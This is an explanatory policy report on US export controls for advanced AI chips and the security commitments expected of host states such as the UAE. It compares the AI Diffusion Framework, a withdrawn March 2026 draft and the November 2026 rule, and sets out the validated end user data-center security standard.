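# Security commitments by states that host data centers in exchange for advanced AI chips

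## What host states receive and what they promise

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and several other countries want large artificial intelligence data centers within their borders. United States export controls cover the chips these data centers use, even when the chips are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States. The United States, the supplier state, allows the chips to be shipped. In return, the host state, where the data center is located, and the companies that own and run it promise to guard the hardware, check who uses it, keep certain owners out and sometimes invest in the United States.

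The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, said in a press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), that companies and countries that accepted certain security measures would get large clusters of chips. BIS never enforced that scheme, but the principle of offering chips in exchange for security commitments has survived.

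### Chips, clusters and computing power

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank IFP that argues for tight controls.

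In January 2025 BIS set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. A single H100 at full speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many. Twenty thousand H100s would need 29 days, or roughly three months at a third of their theoretical speed, which is closer to what a real training run might achieve. Developers also want chips left over for experiments and for serving customers. By June 2025 the Colossus cluster of the American company xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 newer H200s and 30,000 even newer GB200s, by IFP's count. The total number of chips a buyer can link together therefore matters more to an export control agency than the speed of any one chip.

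US rules measure a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main control entry applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (roughly, TPP divided by chip area) of at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher limit. Nvidia's H20, a version cut down for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368.

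Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for bit length but otherwise treats four-bit and eight-bit operations as interchangeable, which they are not for many AI tasks. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 for four-bit operations and 40,000 for eight-bit ones, yet in late 2025 developers were hardly using the four-bit speed for training. A limit written in TPP can therefore overstate the gap between an old chip and a new one. BIS still uses the measure, and an applicant for an export license must add up the TPP of every chip in the order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. An order for 20,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 317 million.

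### How US law applies to a chip from Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100, but US export law applies to the chip through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States can apply its export law to a product made abroad if it is made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose key machines are based on American technology. TSMC depends on American equipment, and its customers design their chips with American software. In 2020, BIS extended the rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The version for advanced chips at first covered only shipments to certain groups of countries. It now covers shipments anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the rules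 in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers" to a new user or use within a single country. A host state therefore cannot avoid the American rules by ordering chips from Taiwan. The coverage of transfers matters most for data centers because it means US law still applies to a chip after delivery.

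Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If a license is required and no exception applies, the seller files an application. BIS reviews it under a policy set in advance for that kind of case, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. BIS can attach conditions to a license it grants. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS these powers.

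The EAR's Country Groups determine how BIS treats each destination. Group A:5 is the most favored. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Other D groups cover narrower concerns, such as missile technology (D:4). A country can be in several groups at once, and BIS can move it. Until July 2026, the UAE was in the general Group B and also in D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4. BIS then removed it from both D groups and put it in A:5 through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

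A better country group usually makes more license exceptions available, but it doesn't remove every restriction. For advanced chips, BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and waived it only for the UAE government and for companies on a list. The law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that exporters must still screen the parties, the end use and any sanctions, and keep records. A firm whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for these chips wherever it operates.

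### Why the United States asks for conditions

Most of the conditions concern China. Chinese factories can make only a small share of the AI chips that Chinese companies want. IFP put their output at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power in 2026 as China. The range is wide because of uncertainty over four-bit operations. Even at the low end, a few large shipments through a third country would make a visible difference.

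In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it fears that such computing power would help train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology to military use, makes the problem harder. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian bodies, so checking a customer's name may reveal little.

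There are two ways around the controls. One is diversion, in which someone resells the chips or ships them to a place the license does not allow. US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100s and H200s into China. The other is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents the chips over a network while they stay in their approved location. Physical security does not prevent this, so the November 2026 rule requires a license for data centers that supply such companies with significant amounts of computing power.

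American policy is less consistent than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that BIS has reviewed some chip sales to China more favorably since January 2026, subject to conditions, and that the government collects a 25 percent charge when the chips pass through the United States for a security review. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers. If the United States allows limited chip sales to China, its concern about host states is better described as concern about chips and computing time that it cannot count.

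Refusing to supply chips to the host states also carries a risk. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, in the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, warned in 2024 that an overprotective policy could drive Gulf countries to the markets of America's adversaries. Based on IFP's production figures, that risk looks modest for 2025 and 2026 because Huawei could not meet demand even inside China, but it grows if Chinese output increases.

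### The exchange

| | In practice | Who can deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Host gets: chips | Permission to import chips above the US limits | US government; the chipmaker then sells |
| Host gets: speed | One approval in place of a license for each shipment | US government |
| Host gets: predictability | A status or quantity that investors can plan around | US government |
| Host side gives: physical and computer security | Guards, inventories, protected networks | Data-center company, with the state behind it |
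| Host side gives: know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Finding out who rents the chips, who owns the renter and what the work is | Data-center company |
| Host side gives: limits on ownership | Keeping out owners from countries of concern | The company and its shareholders, sometimes the state among them |
| Host side gives: export controls of its own | A law against sending chips on, and officials who enforce it | The state alone |
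| Host side gives: investment | Money for projects in the United States | State funds or private companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered faster access to chips early on. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a form of "validated end user" (VEU) status for data centers that BIS has vetted in advance, so that chips could reach them without a new license each time. Investment is the vaguest item in the table. When BIS upgraded the UAE, it mentioned the country's investments of over $1 trillion in the United States as background, but did not make any sum a condition.

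Predictability is the least reliable part of what a host state receives. US law exempts export control rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, hear comments and wait before the rule takes effect. BIS put a rule on public display on November 16, 2026, and by November 19 exporters needed licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with an American parent that met certain conditions. Favorable treatment can also be provisional. The approvals of two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, lapse on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

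### Whom the promises bind

Most of the conditions bind companies, and they do so under American law. For example, the January 2026 policy on sales to China, which BIS published in the Federal Register as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires the recipient to run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, but it requires no promise from a government. The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach to data centers elsewhere. If an operator starts to supply significant computing power to companies with a Chinese parent, the operator, the owner or whoever makes the transfer must get a license.

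The American government has well-established ways to punish companies. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which bars it from receiving many American goods without a license.

A host government is normally not a party to the license, and its promises are usually made in separate assurances, many of them unpublished. In the UAE rule, BIS cites the country's "commitment to implementing effective export controls" and a framework that the US and the UAE agreed to in May 2025, but it published neither text with the rule. Outsiders can therefore read which companies may receive chips and under which paragraph, but not what the UAE promised to do, by when, or what happens if it fails.

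In November 2026, BIS threatened governments in general terms, saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and would consider import restrictions, new license requirements or a less favorable status in the export control system. The United States could take these measures even against a country that had promised nothing. They give a host government a reason to prevent evasion but do not define its obligations.

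Companies cannot perform all the security duties themselves. If a crate of servers lands at the host's airport but never arrives at the data center, a careful operator will notice the gap in its inventory and report it. But the operator has no power to search a freight company's warehouse, stop the crate at the port of exit or arrest the person who sold it. Customs officers and police have that power, provided the host's law makes the resale an offense.

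Disclosure also depends partly on the state. A seller of computing power can ask customers who their owners are and refuse those who don't answer adequately. But only the state can require companies to register their real owners, or change a secrecy law that forbids the operator to give customer records to a foreign agency. American officials also need the host state's consent to carry out inspections. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but in China it has had trouble inspecting even the users it licensed.

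An operator can hire guards and build walls, but protecting a site in the Gulf from missiles requires a military. The US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 made this need less theoretical. The host government is also a possible threat, because it could seize the chips or order the operator to let someone use them. No promise by the operator would prevent that, so the assurance has to come from the government.

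### Timeline

- September 2024: BIS completes the rule that creates validated end user status for data centers, and publishes it on October 2.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorts all countries into three tiers for chip exports.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework; the United States and the UAE agree on technology cooperation.
- November 2025: The Commerce Department authorizes chip exports to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.
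- March 2026: The Congressional Research Service reports members of Congress divided over the arrangement for chip sales to China.
- July 2026: BIS moves the UAE to Country Group A:5 and lets its government and listed companies receive advanced chips without a license.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the framework, restricts remote access by companies with a Chinese parent and adds license requirements for five countries.

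## Deciding which countries need an agreement and how many chips they may buy

The United States does not need a security agreement with every country that buys AI chips. A university that wants a hundred chips poses little risk, and an ally with strict export controls may not need to make new commitments. The United States therefore needs a rule for which buyers must make security commitments and how many chips they may buy in return.

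Since January 2025 the US government has adopted two rules on which countries need an agreement and how many chips they may buy, and drafted another. The AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers and capped purchases by those in the middle tier. The draft, which leaked in March 2026, sorted data centers by size. The rule in force since November 2026 lists countries from which chips are likely to be diverted. It is the only one of the three that BIS has enforced, and it requires the least of host governments.

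### Three tiers and a cap

BIS published the Framework on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination and where the buyer was headquartered.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use there without a license. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Group D:5), which could expect refusal. All other countries were in the middle tier. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the repeal, counts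 more than 120 of them.

A buyer in a middle-tier country had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit. BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). The chip counts below convert those limits to H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Way of buying in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | H100-class chips | Counts against the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 | No |
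| Ordinary licenses, whole country, through 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, if the government signs an arrangement with Washington | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user, per company per country, through 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

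The figure of 1,700 chips for small orders is a White House estimate, reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. To double its cap, and so gain another 50,000 chips, a government had to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with American policy. This was the only case in which the Framework published the number of chips a host state would gain in return for a commitment.

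Companies could get many more chips than governments could if BIS approved them as validated end users (VEUs). BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary company, ABC. Before ABC becomes a VEU, every chip it buys under a license counts against the host country's allocation. Once it becomes a national VEU, it needs no further licenses and has its own allocation. Any company could apply unless it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Only companies from the top tier could apply for universal status, which covered sites in many countries at once.

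The cap of 50,000 limited only the chips that could go to companies BIS had not vetted, so a country's total could be higher. A middle-tier country with two national VEUs could have had 640,000 chips outside its cap.

Because the limits were set in TPP, they also allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, counting its fast four-bit operations. At that rating, the basic cap would have covered about 13,200 chips and the small-order exemption about 450.

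### The argument over the caps

Licensing officers normally review one order at a time. Ten orders of 20,000 chips may each look harmless, but together they would make one of the largest clusters in the world. Under a national cap, officials have to count the orders together. BIS gave a similar reason, saying it wanted to limit the spread of the most advanced models and of the "largest clusters at any given time".

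The cap was too high to keep a middle-tier country from training a model at BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s, running at a third of its theoretical speed, would reach that threshold in about 70 days with 16-bit operations, the usual basis for training estimates, or about 35 days with eight-bit ones. The cap could still keep unvetted buyers well behind the leaders, whose clusters were already several times that size in 2025.

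A worldwide license requirement also leaves no license-free country where a reseller could set up and smuggle chips onward. The VEU route gave companies a reason to spend money on security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the Framework's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters to buyers who accepted safeguards.

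The chip industry objected to almost all of this. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told BIS that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and rested on inaccurate data. BIS had said in the preamble that the rule would address "only the starkest risks" and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. SIA called this incorrect because the license regime and the quotas covered mainstream computing products, including some consumer products and older chips already in use worldwide, regardless of the buyer's purpose or the size of the cluster.

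BIS partly addressed this problem with the small-order exemption, which let a hospital or a university buy far more chips than it was likely to need, so the cap should not have constrained small buyers. The exemption did less to reduce paperwork, since a seller still had to classify the product, check the customer and keep a running total. SIA's complaint about paperwork therefore seems right, but it supports a narrower list of products better than it supports having no caps.

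Middle-tier governments had a different grievance. The middle tier included Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria. When BIS dropped the Framework in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged US relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

In the tier's defense, it did not set a final limit on chips. A Polish company could become a national VEU on the same terms as anyone else, and Poland could sign an arrangement. But the chance to apply for more chips is little consolation to a government that has been told it is less trusted than its neighbor. The line between Germany and Poland was also hard to explain on security grounds. EU members trade freely with one another, so chips in Germany are not obviously harder to move than chips in Poland.

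The most consequential objection was that capped countries would buy chips from China. Gayed writes that the Framework drove allied governments to negotiate with other hardware suppliers. Chinese chipmakers could not meet even domestic demand in 2025 and 2026, so the concern is more plausible over ten years. A country that expects the cap to last might train its engineers on Chinese hardware and software early, then buy Chinese chips when they become available.

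BIS offered such a country little reassurance about the long run. It presented the Framework as a three-year roadmap that would make the rules predictable, but declined to name allocations for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the industry. Data centers take years to build and pay for, so an investor who broke ground in 2026 might not have finished before the published limits ran out at the end of 2027.

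### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Framework, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the agency promised to issue a formal notice of rescission, instruct enforcement officers not to enforce the rule in the meantime, and replace it "in the future".

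On the same day, BIS warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating US export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that this was one of three guidance documents issued with the announcement; the others dealt with diversion and the use of chips to train AI models. The United States was now responding differently to the fear that buyers would turn to China. It would stop rationing its own chips and threaten those who used the Chinese alternatives.

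The administration wanted to deal with countries one by one. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security on sharing American technology with "trusted foreign countries", and adds that new restrictions could give Washington leverage in trade negotiations. A license that Washington may refuse gives it more leverage than a published cap, because under a cap every country knows in advance what it will get.

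BIS took 18 months to issue the notice of rescission. In early 2026, it had still not formally rescinded the Framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. An exporter who ignored the Framework was therefore relying on a press release. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required BIS to send it to Congress before it took effect.

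The delay also blurred a restriction that both administrations wanted to keep. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion:

1. In November 2023, BIS began to require a license for advanced chips sold to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even when those companies operated elsewhere.
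2. In January 2025, the Framework moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, from the section of the EAR on end users to the section that set up the worldwide license regime.
3. In May 2025, BIS said that it would not enforce the new requirements in the Framework.

It is unclear whether the headquarters requirement lapsed with the rest of the Framework. The requirement was older than the Framework, but its current wording was part of it. A seller in Malaysia with a Chinese-owned customer could conclude either that the requirement still applies or that it has lapsed.

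BIS answered on May 31, 2026, with guidance that the requirement applied worldwide. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licenses during an 18-month gap. It also reports that Trump officials dispute that there was a gap. If they are right, some of those sales were illegal when they were made. Eighteen months also looks too long, since little more than a year passed between the announcement and the guidance.

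During this episode, an operator in a host state could have followed BIS's announcements closely and still not known whether it could lawfully sell chips to a Chinese company's local subsidiary.

### The draft that sorted by size

Commerce sent a possible replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation," to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as a "more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI technology abroad.

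The government never published the draft, so its terms are known only from press reports in March 2026. These reports described thresholds at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The requirements increased with the size of the installation, starting with assurances from the host government, then adding visits by American inspectors and, for the largest sites, investment in data centers in the United States.

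This design makes good sense for security, because the danger of a data center depends more on its computing power than on which list its country is on. A rule based on size also avoids insulting any country. It would have made the host government a party to every big project, whereas the Framework did so only for countries that wanted a higher cap.

The investment demand is harder to defend on security grounds and is better understood as part of the price of the chips. Money for a data center in Texas does nothing to stop chips from leaving a warehouse in Jakarta. The investment could make a host state more reluctant to anger Washington, but the state's need for more chips already does that.

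Unlike under the national cap, a buyer could also get around a rule based on the size of each installation by building several sites that are each below a threshold and networking them. To prevent that, BIS would have to count linked sites as one, as it now does in its remote-access controls.

Commerce withdrew the rule on March 13, fifteen days after submitting it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post that reported the withdrawal the next day, gives no reason for it. Disagreement within the administration is a plausible explanation. The bureau was also poorly equipped to defend a complicated rule, given the significant staff turnover, long government shutdown and slower license processing described in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). According to a July 2026 statement,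 no replacement for the Framework was planned.

### Five named countries

The rule that BIS put on display on November 16, 2026 removes the worldwide license requirement and restores the older one for destinations in Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which were not on those lists.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives diversion as the reason. In the summary of the rule it calls the risk in these countries "higher-than-normal", but further on it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a different standard. A country with a somewhat raised risk might reasonably ask how to get off the list, while an unacceptable risk suggests that something has already gone wrong. In Singapore, at least, US officials suspect a company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026),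 in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The list can grow quickly because the Commerce Secretary may add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But Commerce may not be the department that matters most. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A host government that wants to stay off the list would be wise to talk to other offices besides BIS, which issues the licenses.

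Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries. Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report these transactions. The reports are monthly, and Gayed gives December 1, 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle.

The exemption makes some sense as a way to control diversion, because American courts can easily reach an American company, and the company has a lot to lose. But it also means that a Malaysian company needs a license to build a data center in Johor, while an American competitor could build next door without a license. The host state gets computing power either way, but it needs the US government's consent if it wants the data center to be locally owned.

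The exemption covers only the five named countries. An American company building in Saudi Arabia still needs a license because the country is in Group D:4, but the same company building in Malaysia does not, even though BIS has just called Malaysia a diversion risk.

Being named also puts a country's chip designers at a disadvantage. When a factory makes an advanced logic chip for an outside designer, US rules require it to presume that the chip is a controlled data-center chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in a country that needs a license for advanced chips. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore have more trouble getting its products made.

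Compared with what exporters could do on November 15, the rule made it harder to send chips to five countries and changed much less for the rest. Gayed's description of it as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy fits the text, which deletes country caps for most of the world, but those caps never restricted anyone in practice. Even small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the Framework, because BIS deleted the exemption for small orders along with the caps. A Brazilian university that wants a hundred H100s, for example, now needs a license.

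The rule is also not quite final. BIS made it effective at once but is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

### What survived from the Framework

BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets private companies outside restricted countries receive certain chips to develop, produce or store such products. Most of the rest is gone, including the tiers, the caps, the license exception for favored allies and the controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

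Accounts of the rule are less clear about what happened to the data-center VEU program. Gayed writes that BIS removed the program's framework from section 748.15 of the EAR, but elsewhere in the same article he says only that it removed the program's "caps". The first would end the route by which a company earns standing approval, while the second would remove the national and universal versions, with their allocations, and leave the original program in place.

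The data-center VEU program probably went back to its 2024 form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in a separate rule that year, and the Framework only revised it. In November 2026 BIS said it was rescinding the Framework, which would not by itself undo an earlier rule. The list of amended regulations includes part 748, which contains the VEU provisions, but BIS would have had to amend that part whether or not it kept the program. Because this conclusion is an inference from how the rules were made, a company planning to apply should first check the current wording of section 748.15.

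If the program survived, it is less useful than before in most countries, because companies there no longer need the licenses it spares them. It would still matter in the five named countries and in places like Saudi Arabia.

### An order for 150,000 chips

Suppose a country in the old middle tier wants a data center, owned by a local company, with 150,000 H100-class chips. That is as many H100s as xAI had in Colossus in June 2025. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the order comes to about 2.37 billion TPP.

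Under the Framework, the country's basic cap would have covered a third of the order. If the government had signed an arrangement with Washington, the cap would have covered two thirds, leaving a gap of about 50,000 chips. Filling that gap through the small-order exemption would have been impractical, since it would have taken 30 separate buyers, each purchasing the yearly maximum, for what is really one data center. The company's practical option was to become a national VEU, with an allocation of 320,000 chips, more than twice the order. An American cloud company with universal status could also have built the site, but only if it owned the equivalent of at least 2.1 million H100s worldwide, because the site's 150,000 could make up no more than 7 percent of its total.

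Under the March 2026 draft, the order would have fallen between the thresholds of 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The host government would have had to give assurances and probably admit inspectors, but the investment requirement seems to have applied only to larger orders. If the drafters were counting in GB300s, however, the order was equivalent to only about 40,000 chips by total processing performance (TPP) and would have fallen below the 100,000-chip threshold.

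Under the November 2026 rule, the number of chips hardly matters, and the answer depends on the country:

- **A country on none of the lists**, such as Poland: the company needs no license because of the destination, and the government need not promise anything.
- **One of the five named countries**, such as Malaysia: the local company needs a license for the chips. An American owner would not, if the exporter files its reports.
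- **A country in Group D:4**, such as Saudi Arabia: the company needs a license, and so would an American owner.

In all three, a license is necessary if the company has a Chinese parent, or if the seller knows that the site will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

| | AI Diffusion Framework | Draft of March 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
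|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts buyers by | Country, then company status | Size of installation | Named countries and older country lists |
| Limit for the 150,000-chip order | 50,000 or 100,000 under the country cap; 320,000 for a national VEU | No fixed cap reported | No fixed cap |
| What the host government must promise | An arrangement with Washington, if it wants the higher cap | Assurances, probably with inspection visits | Nothing in general; BIS may attach conditions to a license |
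| Fate | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Withdrawn March 13, 2026 | In force since November 19, 2026 |

Under the Framework, a government could look up that a particular kind of agreement would let it buy another 50,000 chips. No such table is published now, so a government that needs a license for its data center has to ask the US government what would be enough, and the answer may differ between countries. The United Arab Emirates negotiated its place in Country Group A:5 this way. A country without the UAE's money or diplomatic influence has no published terms to cite when asking for the same status.

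## Setting the security standard for a data center

Host governments have no published terms to work from, but BIS has published a detailed data center security standard for validated end users (VEUs), as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Its 19 paragraphs cover topics from guard patrols to the disposal of old chips.

Supplement No. 10 is probably no longer law. It entered the EAR with the AI Diffusion Framework and was still there in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the Framework. The supplement is still useful to operators because BIS can write the same conditions into a license or an approval letter.

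### Becoming a validated end user

Until the autumn of 2024 the VEU program covered only China and India. On September 30 BIS announced, in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), that it would add data centers. The rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, applied to any country where advanced chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo. It set up this procedure:

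1. The host government contacts the US Commerce and State Departments and gives assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.
2. The company, or an exporter that wants to supply it, applies to BIS. The application lists current and potential customers, dealings with sanctioned organizations, the security of each site, the network design and the computing power that each type of use will need.
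3. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews the application, with BIS's parent department, Commerce, in the chair. It considers the company's export-control record and foreign relationships, and whether officials should visit the site before approval.
4. If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter naming the goods the company may receive and the conditions it must meet.
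5. Before the first shipment, the company certifies to the exporter that it will comply. Twice a year it then reports to BIS on its chips, how it is using them and who its customers are.

BIS expected about ten applications.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the applicant's government "will need to engage" the two departments. The regulation itself is worded less strongly. Its paragraph on how the committee judges applicants mentions the host country's export controls and its support for multilateral control regimes, but not assurances. BIS also published little detail about what assurances a government should offer, so a company could do everything in its power and still be rejected because its government had not given them.

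In January 2025 the Framework divided data-center VEUs into universal and national types. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes the universal authorization as being for data centers that own their computing capacity. That authorization would not clearly have covered a project in which a local fund owns the chips and an American company runs them.

Supplement No. 10 also made the host government's assurance a firm requirement for many applicants. A company from a middle-tier country could become a national VEU only if its government had a "government-to-government arrangement" with the United States. Host governments therefore had to take part to get any local company approved, as well as to double their country's chip cap. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of the companies that relied on it, and a company could lose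 its chip supply even if its data center was well run.

BIS could also revoke a company's status, in one country or worldwide, because of the company's own failures, and could refuse it further licenses. But neither the 2024 regulation nor the supplement provides for recovering chips already delivered. Revocation therefore mainly limits a data center's expansion, and is less of a deterrent to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

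Under the 2024 rule, security conditions attached to particular goods end once those goods no longer need a license for their destination. If a license exception becomes available, its terms apply instead. When the United States upgrades a host state's licensing status, it may therefore release companies there from earlier security promises, even though the upgrade does not make their servers any more secure.

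### What Supplement No. 10 requires

The middle column below summarizes BIS's text. The last column lists tasks that a company would struggle to do alone. The supplement does not assign these tasks to anyone.

| Subject | What the company must do or show | Help it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | No windows in server areas; a guard patrol around the clock, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response; parts of the Pentagon's building standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence | Police or soldiers, if attackers are too strong for private guards |
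| Computer systems | The controls that US agencies require for cloud services holding highly sensitive unclassified data (FedRAMP High), plus nine others; a yearly certificate from an accredited assessor | Little, apart from letting the assessor work |
| Staff | A vetting plan for everyone with access; a program to detect insider threats | Criminal records, and checks for ties to foreign intelligence |
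| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries | Possibly changes to the national telephone network |
| Transport | A security plan agreed with the chip supplier, an unbroken record of custody, inspection on arrival | Customs checks and police investigations |
| Model weights | Storage on devices that no other organization uses; limits on how fast data can leave | A promise not to seize the weights or demand access |
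| Records | Five years of records, available to BIS on request | Laws that allow the company to hand them over |
| Reports | A count of chips every February 1 and August 1, including those lost, broken, moved or sold | Customs data against which to check the count |
| Moves between countries | For universal VEUs, 60 days' notice to BIS | Export controls in the country the chips leave |
| Disposal | Wiping and disposal that others can verify | A law against illegal resale |

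BIS gave companies a year to prepare for the supplement's paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff, which had a starting date of January 15, 2026, according to JD Supra. By then BIS had been saying for eight months that it would not enforce the Framework, so no company ever had to prove that it met those requirements under the supplement.

The staff vetting rules are mostly about China. The supplement denies unescorted access to people under US sanctions and to anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. Former employees of ordinary Chinese companies need extra checks. An operator can ask an engineer for a list of past employers, but it can't easily find out whether one of them was a front for an intelligence service, though the host state might know. The rules don't exclude former officers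 of the host state's own intelligence service, which is a serious omission if that state is one of the threats.

The company must eliminate any dependence on equipment that the US telecommunications regulator has listed as a security risk, which includes Huawei's. This is easy enough for the switches inside the building, but the data center reaches its customers through cables and exchanges that a national carrier may own. The supplement does not define "dependence" clearly enough to show whether those count. If they do, a data center's compliance could depend on the state's earlier choice of telephone network.

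The company has 30 days to report a theft in transit. Smugglers could move a pallet of servers across several borders in that time, so the deadline is too long if the aim is to recover the chips. If customs officers checked serial numbers against the shipping record, they could report anything missing on the day the shipment arrived.

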